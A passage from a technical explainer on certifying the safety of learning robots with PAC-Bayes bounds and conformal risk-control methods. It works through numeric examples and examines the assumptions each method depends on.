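| 100 | 6.5 |
| 617 (situation persists with probability 0.99) | 16 |
| 1,000 | 20 |

Returns in this example cannot exceed 100, so a margin of 6.5 still leaves a useful lower bound for a good policy. According to Zitouni and colleagues, an earlier PAC-Bayes bound for reinforcement learning needed data proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, whereas theirs needs data proportional to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 million and 100.

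### Training from the buffer, certifying on new rollouts

Zitouni and colleagues build the bound into an algorithm, PB-SAC, which extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC is an off-policy method in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and other networks, the critics, estimate the value of those actions. Most of the training is ordinary SAC, with batches of 256 transitions from a replay buffer of one million.

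Every 20,000 steps, PB-SAC runs the current policy for 100 new trajectories of up to 500 steps. It estimates τ from these trajectories, then adjusts the posterior on one part of them and computes the certificate on the other. The trajectories stay intact and in order because the theorem accounts for dependence within a trajectory and does not apply to shuffled transitions. The mean of the posterior then becomes the new actor, which stays frozen while the critics adapt to it.

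The posterior is a normal distribution over the network's weights, with an initial standard deviation of 0.01 for each weight. Such a small standard deviation makes the divergence very sensitive to training. The actor has more than 65,000 weights, and moving 65,000 of them by 0.001 each gives a divergence of 325. In the example above, this would raise the margin at τ = 1 from 0.65 to 4.1. PB-SAC therefore periodically moves the prior close to the current posterior. This is valid because the robot collects the next certification data only after the prior has moved.

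The final certificate doesn't need the divergence penalty. Once PB-SAC has adjusted the posterior on the first part of the trajectories, that posterior doesn't depend on the second part. An engineer could therefore use it as the prior for the second part, which would make the divergence zero and reduce the margin in the example from 0.65 to 0.41. The penalty is still useful while adjusting the posterior because it discourages overfitting.

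The researchers tested PB-SAC on HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator in which an agent learns to move a simulated body forward. PB-SAC's returns were competitive with SAC's, so computing certificates did not noticeably harm learning. The certificates became informative within 100,000 steps in HalfCheetah, and they rose as the policies improved in all four tasks. On a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, PB-SAC eventually outperformed both SAC and PBAC, an algorithm that uses a PAC-Bayes bound to guide exploration.

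The plots compare each certificate with the average return on the recorded trajectories. Each certificate is that average minus a margin, so it is always below the average. Checking the certificates would require many more trajectories after each certificate is computed, to see how often the certificates exceed the true expected return.

Zitouni and colleagues' safety certificate concerns whether a measured return will hold up on new trajectories, which they distinguish from whether a robot avoids obstacles. A robot with a high return can still collide often, as in the earlier example of the crowded corridor.

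### An estimate inside the guarantee

PB-SAC does not know τ, so it estimates it from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades. Overestimating τ only widens the margin, but underestimating it makes the certificate overconfident, and even a modest error can void it. Suppose that τ is 100 in the example but the engineer enters 64. The margin shrinks by only a fifth, from 6.5 to 5.2. But the theorem no longer guarantees any positive probability that the bound holds, let alone the stated 95%, because a margin of 5.2 barely covers the divergence of 5 and leaves no room for δ. The true failure probability may still be low, since such bounds are usually conservative.

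Zitouni and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They start from a deliberately high estimate, check the rewards against other signals such as features of the state, and keep the largest value found so far. These precautions help with slow changes that show up in the recorded signals, but they can't detect an event missing from the data. Suppose a robot's wheel jams in one of every thousand trajectories and then stays jammed. After the jam, the robot's future depends heavily on its past, but there is about a 90% chance that a sample of 100 trajectories will contain no jam.

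The researchers also ran PB-SAC on HalfCheetah with fixed values of τ from 1 to 1,000. The certificates fell as τ rose, but they judged them still meaningful even at 1,000 and concluded that overestimating τ is workable. The experiment measures how much a larger τ lowers the certificate, but because the true τ is unknown, it can't show which value is large enough.

A high τ makes the margin large when there are so few trajectories. With 100 trajectories and the paper's δ of 0.1, the margin at τ = 1,000 is 36 times the largest reward, even if the divergence is zero. The floor is then positive only if the estimated return is more than 36% of the maximum.

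### Weights, repeated certificates and random policies

The importance weights cause a problem that a better estimate of τ would not solve. Policies drawn from the posterior differ slightly from the one that generated the trajectories, so PB-SAC reweights the returns. Changing one early action can change the weight of a whole trajectory. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, this could move the average by up to 100/1,000 = 0.1, but the formula allows at most 0.001. Zitouni and colleagues assume that every weighted reward is between 0 and R_max, but this doesn't limit how many weighted rewards one action can change. The formula is sound for the unweighted returns of the policy that generated the trajectories.

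Capping large weights provably keeps the floor valid, for the same reason as capping returns in the previous section. PB-SAC instead rescales the weights to lie between 0 and 1, which the paper describes as equally conservative. If the rescaled weights add up to 1, as in an ordinary weighted average, the argument for capping does not apply. For example, if every trajectory has an importance weight of 0.1, the rescaled average is ten times the weighted average it replaces.

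PB-SAC also computes about 50 certificates over a million training steps. Each has a failure probability of δ = 0.1, so on average up to five may be wrong. An engineer who picks the policy with the highest certificate needs a guarantee that covers all 50. By Boole's inequality, setting δ = 0.002 for each certificate is enough. With a divergence of 5, this widens the margins by only 23%.

Each certificate covers only the posterior that was certified. The actor changes when training resumes, so the engineer has to save the certified version. The certificate is also a lower bound on the average expected return over policies drawn from the posterior, not on the return of each policy. If half of the policies have an expected return of 90 and the other half 50, a floor of 65 holds for the average of 70 but not for the policies at 50. To match the certificate, the robot would have to draw a new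 policy from the posterior for every trip. An engineer who wants to deploy the mean policy should certify that policy directly.

### Certificates that avoid the mixing time

Since fresh trips by a frozen policy are independent of each other, an engineer can treat each complete trip as a single observation. In the example, its discounted return lies between 0 and 100. The same PAC-Bayes proof then gives a margin of

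$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2}{1{,}000}\left(5+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{0.05}\right)}\approx 9.1$$

with no mixing time to estimate. It also covers properly weighted returns, as long as the engineer caps each one at 100. This is wider than the 6.5 for τ = 100, but narrower than the 20 for τ = 1,000. The two bounds are equal at τ = 199. For τ above that, the formula for correlated steps gives a worse floor than one that ignores everything known about the steps.

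Some robots work continuously, so they produce no independent episodes to count. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) offers an alternative that replaces the mixing time with a related quantity, the pseudo-spectral gap. Zitouni and colleagues considered it but note that estimating this gap from data currently requires a finite number of states or a specific model of the process. Neither condition suits a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

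Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, split a process into cycles at the moments when it starts afresh, as a warehouse robot might whenever it returns to its dock. The cycles are independent of each other, although the steps within a cycle may depend on each other in any way. Their bound uses the observed cycle lengths, but one term remains unknown because it depends on how often extremely long cycles occur.

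That term disappears if the engineer can guarantee a maximum length L, for example by making the robot return to its dock after a set time. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as whether a person is within a metre of the robot, the margin is then

$$\frac{3\sqrt{\ln(J/\delta)\sum_j\Delta_j^2}+2L\left(\ln(J/\delta)+1\right)}{\sum_j\Delta_j}$$

where Δⱼ is the length of the j-th complete cycle and J is a small number that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. For 10,000 cycles of 60 seconds and L = 60, J is 30 and the margin at 95% confidence is 0.077. Here all cycles have the same length, so Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the 10,000 cycle averages and gives a two-sided margin of only 0.014. The new bound is useful when cycle lengths vary. It also relies on each cycle really being a fresh start. If crowds in the warehouse last for hours, a return to the dock does not reset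 them.

### Freezing a policy and thinning its returns

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) completely separates certification from training. The researchers trained policies on five MuJoCo tasks with REDQ, another off-policy algorithm that uses a replay buffer and several critics. They then froze each policy and recorded 100 validation episodes and 100 test episodes. They computed the certificate from the validation episodes and checked it against the test episodes.

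This certificate is an upper bound on the expected squared error of a model that predicts the policy's discounted return. A small bound doesn't mean that the policy is good, since a robot that crashes into the same wall on every trip also has predictable returns. The certificate can be converted into a lower bound on the average return, because the average prediction differs from the average return by at most the square root of the expected squared error. But that error includes the random variation of the returns. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, the lower bound is at least 20 below the average prediction, even with a perfect predictor. By contrast, the plain average of 100 fresh returns has a standard error of only 2.

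To compute the ceiling, the paper uses *recursive PAC-Bayes*, which divides the validation data into portions and uses the predictor distribution from one portion as the prior for the next. The expected error of the latest predictor equals a fraction of the previous predictor's error plus a remainder, and the method bounds these two terms separately. For example, if the previous predictor has a certified error of at most 0.10, the fraction is one half, and the remainder is at most 0.02, then the latest predictor's error is at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. The remainder often varies less than the full error, so the method can bound it with a narrower margin.

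The paper describes the resulting certificates as tight, but in its detailed results a simpler bound was often tighter. The simpler bound uses one part of the data to build a prior and the rest to compute the certificate. Much of the tightness therefore seems to come from a prior based on data from the frozen policy, and the recursion may not be necessary.

These calculations assume independent data, but returns from neighbouring steps of an episode are almost the same number. The paper therefore *thins* them, keeping the return from only every fifth or every third step. The gap is small compared with the time span that a return covers. For returns five steps apart,

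$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^4r_{t+4}+\gamma^5G_{t+5}$$

With γ = 0.99, γ⁵ is 0.951, so the two returns share about 95% of their weight. Even if rewards at different steps were independent, the returns would have a correlation of 0.95.

The certificate averages squared errors, which are somewhat less correlated. For normally distributed returns and a model that always predicts their mean, squared errors five steps apart have a correlation of 0.90. Keeping every fifth step of a 1,000-step episode leaves 200 values, which are about as informative as 10 independent ones. Keeping every third step, or every step, also gives the equivalent of about 10. Thinning therefore discards little information, but the remaining values are still far from independent.

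With 100 such episodes, an analyst would count 20,000 values instead of 1,000, which would make a margin based on Hoeffding's inequality about 4.5 times too narrow. The analyst would have to keep only about one step in 150 to bring the correlation between neighbouring squared errors below 0.05. Correlated rewards could require longer gaps.

Averaging the squared errors within each episode solves the problem without thinning. Given a predictor fitted to other episodes, the 100 averages are independent. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 12% of the error's possible range at 95% confidence. This is much wider than the margin for 20,000 independent values, but it uses the correct sample size.

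### The cost of new episodes

Reusing the buffer requires no new episodes, but it has the problems described in the previous sections: outdated policies, missing trajectories and data that already influenced the policy. Fresh episodes avoid all three but require many more environment steps. Each PB-SAC certificate can take 100 × 500 = 50,000 steps, while the algorithm trains for only 20,000 steps between certificates. Over a full run, certification needs up to 2.5 million steps on top of the million for training. At one step per second, a real robot would need 29 days for all 50 certificates, but only 14 hours for a single one at the end. In a simulator, the same steps require only computing time.

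Fresh trips with an untested policy can also cause harm. Suppose a robot may enter service only if its collision rate is below 0.1%. The engineer can plan 2,995 trips, stop at the first collision, and approve the policy only if every trip is collision-free. A policy with a collision rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the test causes at most one collision. However, the test rejects many acceptable policies. For example, a policy with a collision rate of 0.03% fails about 59% of the time. If the engineer changes the policy and tries again, each attempt can cause another collision, and the engineer must limit the probability of error across all the tests combined.

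Where even one failure may be too many, as with a drug dose or a vehicle at high speed, gated deployment (described in the previous section) keeps the old policy running until the old policy's data show that the new one is better. Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, describes a version for reinforcement learning. It uses asymptotic confidence sequences, so the stated error rate is an approximation for large samples. A simulator provides fresh episodes without physical danger, but a certificate computed from them applies to the real robot only with an additional bound on the difference between simulated and real returns.

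## Conformal guarantees when a policy changes its own data

A certificate from fresh episodes covers only the frozen policy that produced them. *Conformal* methods instead use held-out cases to set a threshold or limit that keeps the error rate on the next case below a chosen level. Recent versions also cover systems whose decisions change which cases come next.

### Calibrating a threshold on held-out cases

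Suppose the delivery robot predicts where a person will be in one second and needs to know how much room to leave around that spot. An engineer records 19 encounters that were not used to train the predictor and measures the error of each prediction. If the next encounter is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest recorded error is therefore 18/20. If that recorded error is 40 cm, a circle with a radius of 40 cm around the predicted position has a 90% chance of containing the next person's actual position.

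This is *conformal prediction*. For n recorded errors and a permitted failure rate α, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works with any predictor, though a bad one makes the circle larger.

*Conformal risk control* works for any bounded loss that a stricter setting can never increase. For example, the robot's camera gives every object a score, and the robot treats objects above a threshold as people. The loss for an image is 1 if the robot misses a person and 0 otherwise, and lowering the threshold can only reduce it. The engineer picks the least strict setting λ that satisfies

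$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where the largest possible loss, B, stands in for the unknown next image. With 499 images and α = 2%, the setting may miss people in at most nine images, because (9 + 1)/500 = 2%.

### Exchangeability and a robot that changes its route

The ranking argument requires the recorded cases and the next one to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the same cases is equally probable. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but some dependent data are too. Suppose half of the building's lights fail on some days. Images from one day are then dependent, because a miss in one makes misses in the others more likely, but every order of those images is still equally probable. A threshold calibrated on some of a day's images is therefore valid for another image from that day, on average over days.

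A shuffled replay buffer also has this property. If an engineer calibrates a threshold on randomly chosen entries that were not used to train the predictor, the guarantee holds for another such entry from the same buffer, but it may not hold for the robot's next trip, which was not part of the shuffle.

Suppose that at the calibrated threshold the detector misses a person in 1% of images from the bright east corridor and 6% of images from the dim west corridor. The old policy takes 80% of its images in the east corridor and the rest in the west, so the detector's overall miss rate is 2%. A new policy takes 80% of its images in the west corridor because that route is shorter. This raises the miss rate to 5%, even though the detector and the threshold are the same.

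### Weighting cases by the orders in which they could have occurred

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, replace the equal chances in the ranking argument with the correct ones. Suppose we know the n + 1 cases but not which of them came last. If f is the probability density of the cases in a given order, the probability that case i came last is

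$$p_i=\frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(n+1)=i} f(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n+1)})}{\sum_{\sigma} f(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n+1)})}$$

where σ runs over all possible orders. For exchangeable data, every pᵢ is 1/(n + 1). Otherwise, each recorded error counts with weight pᵢ when the engineer looks for the 90% point.

Suppose the robot picks its first corridor by tossing a coin. After a collision it switches corridors 90% of the time, and after a clean trip it switches 10% of the time. Two trips produced one collision in the east corridor and one clean trip in the west, so the robot switched corridors between them. The probability of that switch is 90% if the collision came first and 10% if the clean trip came first. The clean trip therefore came last with a probability of 90%, not 50%. The corridors' collision rates cancel, so the calculation requires only the robot's own action probabilities.

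The cancellation assumes that outcomes for a given situation and action don't change over time. The engineer must also know what the algorithm would have done if the data had arrived in a different order. The number of orders grows quickly. With 32 initial cases and ten later ones that the algorithm chose, the exact calculation involves about 5 × 10¹⁵ terms, so Prinster and colleagues consider only the last few choices. Using the last three leaves about 69,000 terms, but the theorem covers only exact weights, so it doesn't apply to this approximation.

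They tested this approximation on simulated protein design, where an algorithm repeatedly picks a protein that it predicts will glow brightly and then updates its predictions. When the algorithm used a neural network and the approximation used the last three or four choices, coverage stayed at or above the target for all ten steps. Coverage fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction and with a correction for a single shift. The method also kept its target coverage over 70 steps of *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which data points to have labelled.

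In the protein experiments, some intervals were infinitely wide. This happens when the next case has more than α of the total weight, because the recorded cases then can't determine a finite limit. Further experiments avoided this by restricting how strongly the algorithm could favor particular proteins.

### Limiting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

Weighted conformal prediction describes uncertainty under a given policy. An engineer who uses it to compare many policies and picks the safest-looking one faces the selection problem from earlier sections. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the choice of policy part of the calibration.

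Their method starts with a policy π₀ whose true risk is at most α, and a new policy π that promises more reward. It mixes them by capping the ratio of their action probabilities at β:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\propto\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)$$

Suppose π₀ goes west on 20% of trips and π on 80%, with the miss rates above and one image per trip.

| β | Share of trips through the west corridor | True miss rate |
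|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 20% (the safe policy) | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 3.5% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 80% (the new policy) | 5.0% |

If the engineer tolerates a miss rate of 4%, the best limit is 1.5. The engineer doesn't know the true rates, so the method estimates the risk for each β from the safe policy's data. It applies an importance weight to each image and adds one imaginary image with the worst loss and the largest possible weight. It starts at the safest β and stops before the first value whose estimated risk exceeds 4%.

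Suppose the safe policy recorded 400 images in the east corridor, with four misses, and 100 in the west corridor, with six misses. The adjusted estimate is 3.98% at β = 1, which passes, and 4.6% at β = 1.5, which fails. The calibrated limit on β is about 1.01, so the robot may use the west corridor for half of its trips. With a hundred times as many images in the same proportions, the limit would be 1.49.

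To apply the limit, the robot draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π), and draws again after a rejection. At β = 1, it accepts every proposal to go east and a quarter of those to go west. This method also works for language models, whose possible answers are too numerous to list.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

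where ϵ limits how much β changes, in relative terms, when one case in the calibration data is exchanged for another. This extra term can be large. In the example with 500 images, leaving out a single miss in the west corridor raises β from 1.01 to 1.5. An ϵ that allows for this is close to 0.5, and the bound is then about 50% instead of 4%. With 50,000 images, the extra term shrinks to about half a percentage point. The true miss rate in the small example is only 3.5%, so the theorem can be very pessimistic, but an engineer who wants to state a 4% limit needs enough data to make β stable.

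The theorem also requires exact weights, but when several earlier policies produced the data, the method approximates those policies with a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

In active learning on three data sets, conformal policy control kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target while the model's predictions improved. In some cases they became more accurate than without the limit, perhaps because the algorithm wasted fewer choices. In a harder test, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic stand-in for molecule design. Without control, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80%. The method limited that share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control. Such high tolerances may be acceptable when failed proposals have minor consequences, but these results provide little evidence about limits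 of 1% or less on physical harm.

### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one deployment

The 90% in the example with 19 encounters is an average over engineers who each record their own 19 encounters. If the errors are i.i.d. and no two are equal, about 42% of these engineers will get a circle that contains the next person less than 90% of the time, and 8% will get one that does so less than 80% of the time. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can record 29 encounters and use the largest error, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

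Conformal policy control likewise limits the average risk over possible calibration sets. Let R be the true risk of the policy that the method selects. The two kinds of guarantee are

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\le\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(R>\alpha)\le\delta$$

and neither implies the other. Suppose α is 4% and δ is 5%. If nine out of ten deployments have no risk and the tenth has a risk of 40%, the average is 4%, but one deployment in ten exceeds the limit. If 95% of deployments have a risk of 4% and the rest always fail, the high-probability guarantee holds, but the average risk is 8.8%. The importance-weighted bounds and PAC-Bayes certificates in earlier sections are of the high-probability kind, which is usually what the buyer of a single robot wants to know. Even then, R is an average over situations. A robot with a miss rate of 4% may still miss people more often in the west corridor.

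In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for the high-probability guarantee while the policy keeps learning. In each round, the method estimates the risk of each policy in a finite set of candidates and adds a safety margin. It may deploy any candidate whose estimate plus margin is at most α. If none qualifies, it uses a known safe policy.

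The margin has to cover the worst underestimate among all candidates, since that candidate could be the one chosen. To set the margin, the method multiplies each recorded case's contribution to the error by a random number from a standard normal distribution, adds up the results for each candidate and keeps the largest total. It repeats this many times and uses the value that only a fraction δ of these largest totals exceed. Similar candidates tend to have similar errors, so the margin can be narrower than with a separate correction for each candidate.

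To compute the weights, the method builds a table of the probability each policy would have given each recorded action, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. In a test with 70 cases, this approximation gave an estimated risk of 2.6%, compared with 2.4% from exact weights for the same sequence of policies.

The guarantee is asymptotic, so the probability of exceeding α is guaranteed to be at most δ only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. The proof assumes that situations are i.i.d., that every policy takes every action with at least some fixed probability, and that the policies gradually stabilize. A learning robot is furthest from meeting these conditions in its first weeks, when it has little data and its policy changes quickly. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one violation over many rounds can be much larger than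 δ.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | Risk | Target α | Permitted failure δ | Did feedback change the policy? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Missed cancers | 4% | 10% | Yes |
| Choosing one of six stocks | Picking the worst stock | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Safety questions for a language model | Errors among answered questions | 10% | 20% | No |
| Filtering medical claims | False claims among those kept | Several | 20% | No |

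The method met its targets in all four tasks, but earned less reward than the alternatives in the cancer and safety-question tasks. Only the first two tasks test the feedback that motivates the method, but the medical task shows how the two guarantees differ in practice. A method that controls the average risk let through more claims, but did not keep the risk below the target in the required share of 1,000 random data splits.

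The safety-question experiment also included a comparison with Learn Then Test, a method designed for i.i.d. data. Learn Then Test met the target when the initial model had supplied 512 or 1,024 of the calibration answers, but exceeded it in later rounds when that model had supplied 4,096. The additional answers came from a model that was no longer in use. The new method, which reweights old answers, stayed below the target in all three settings.

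### When people react to the robot

All the weighting methods assume that an action in a given situation has the same consequences under every policy. They also need policies that choose at random, because a planner that always picks one path gives every other path a probability of zero. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies such a planner for a car near a pedestrian who reacts to it.

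The car stays outside a circle around the pedestrian's predicted position at each moment. If the circle is large, the car stays far away, the pedestrian walks almost as predicted, and the recorded prediction errors are small. This suggests that a smaller circle is enough. But a smaller circle brings the car closer, and the pedestrian may step aside in a way the old data did not contain. Recalibrating therefore changes the policy, which makes the calibration outdated.

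The method breaks this circle with a limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react. Let r be the current radius and q the radius that the latest data support. The constant κ combines two limits: how much the car's path changes with the radius, and how much the pedestrian's path changes with the car's. The next radius r′ must satisfy

$$r'\ge q+\kappa\,|r'-r|$$

If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). For r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.25, this is 1.04 m. The radius shrinks by 0.96 m, so the pedestrian's position can change by at most a quarter of that, or 0.24 m, which equals the difference between the new radius and q. The car then collects new data and repeats the calculation.

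This guarantee is for a particular calibration set. To be 95% sure of 90% coverage with 1,000 recorded runs, the method uses roughly the 94th percentile of the errors instead of the 90th, a correction from Hoeffding's inequality. The first radius must be safe, and κ must be a true upper limit below 1. The limit on real pedestrians' reactions isn't known, and an estimate that is too low invalidates the guarantee.

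In a simulation with a 90% coverage target, the method kept its coverage while the radius shrank and settled near 0.78. When the method recalibrated without the allowance for reactions, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes but recovered once the radius stabilised. With only one calibration, the radius was about 0.54 and coverage stayed near zero.

In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m, with coverage above 90%. Every method avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way, so this test is weak evidence of which method is safer. The simulation used κ = 0.6, but the proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3. The simulation also used the largest of five separately calibrated radii to cover all five drones at once. If each drone leaves its circle at most 10% of the time, the chance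 that at least one leaves could be as high as 50%.

### What a replay buffer would have to record

Like importance-weighted bounds, the weighting methods need action probabilities, which an ordinary replay buffer doesn't store. If several policies filled the buffer, the methods also need the probability each policy would have given every recorded action, so the system must save the policies or those probabilities. For policies that never take some actions, Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing in a small share of the safe policy. The calibration cases must also be kept out of training, whereas replay normally trains on everything in the buffer.

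Many agents also lack a safe starting policy. They begin with an untrained network, so their oldest data come from their worst policy. They could instead start with a cautious policy designed by an engineer, but that policy must occasionally take the actions that the new policy tends to take.

A stable distribution of situations is the hardest requirement to meet. In medical diagnosis, one decision usually doesn't determine who the next patient is, but a robot's new policy changes the states it encounters. Treating a whole trip as one case solves this problem if every trip starts afresh, but long trips again produce very large ratios. If the new policy makes each action on a 60-step trip 5% more likely than the safe policy does, the ratio for the whole trip is 1.05⁶⁰, or about 19. A limit of β = 1.5 would reject more than nine out of ten such trips, and the robot would have to decide before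 setting off. Guo and colleagues leave safe exploration in reinforcement learning to future work.
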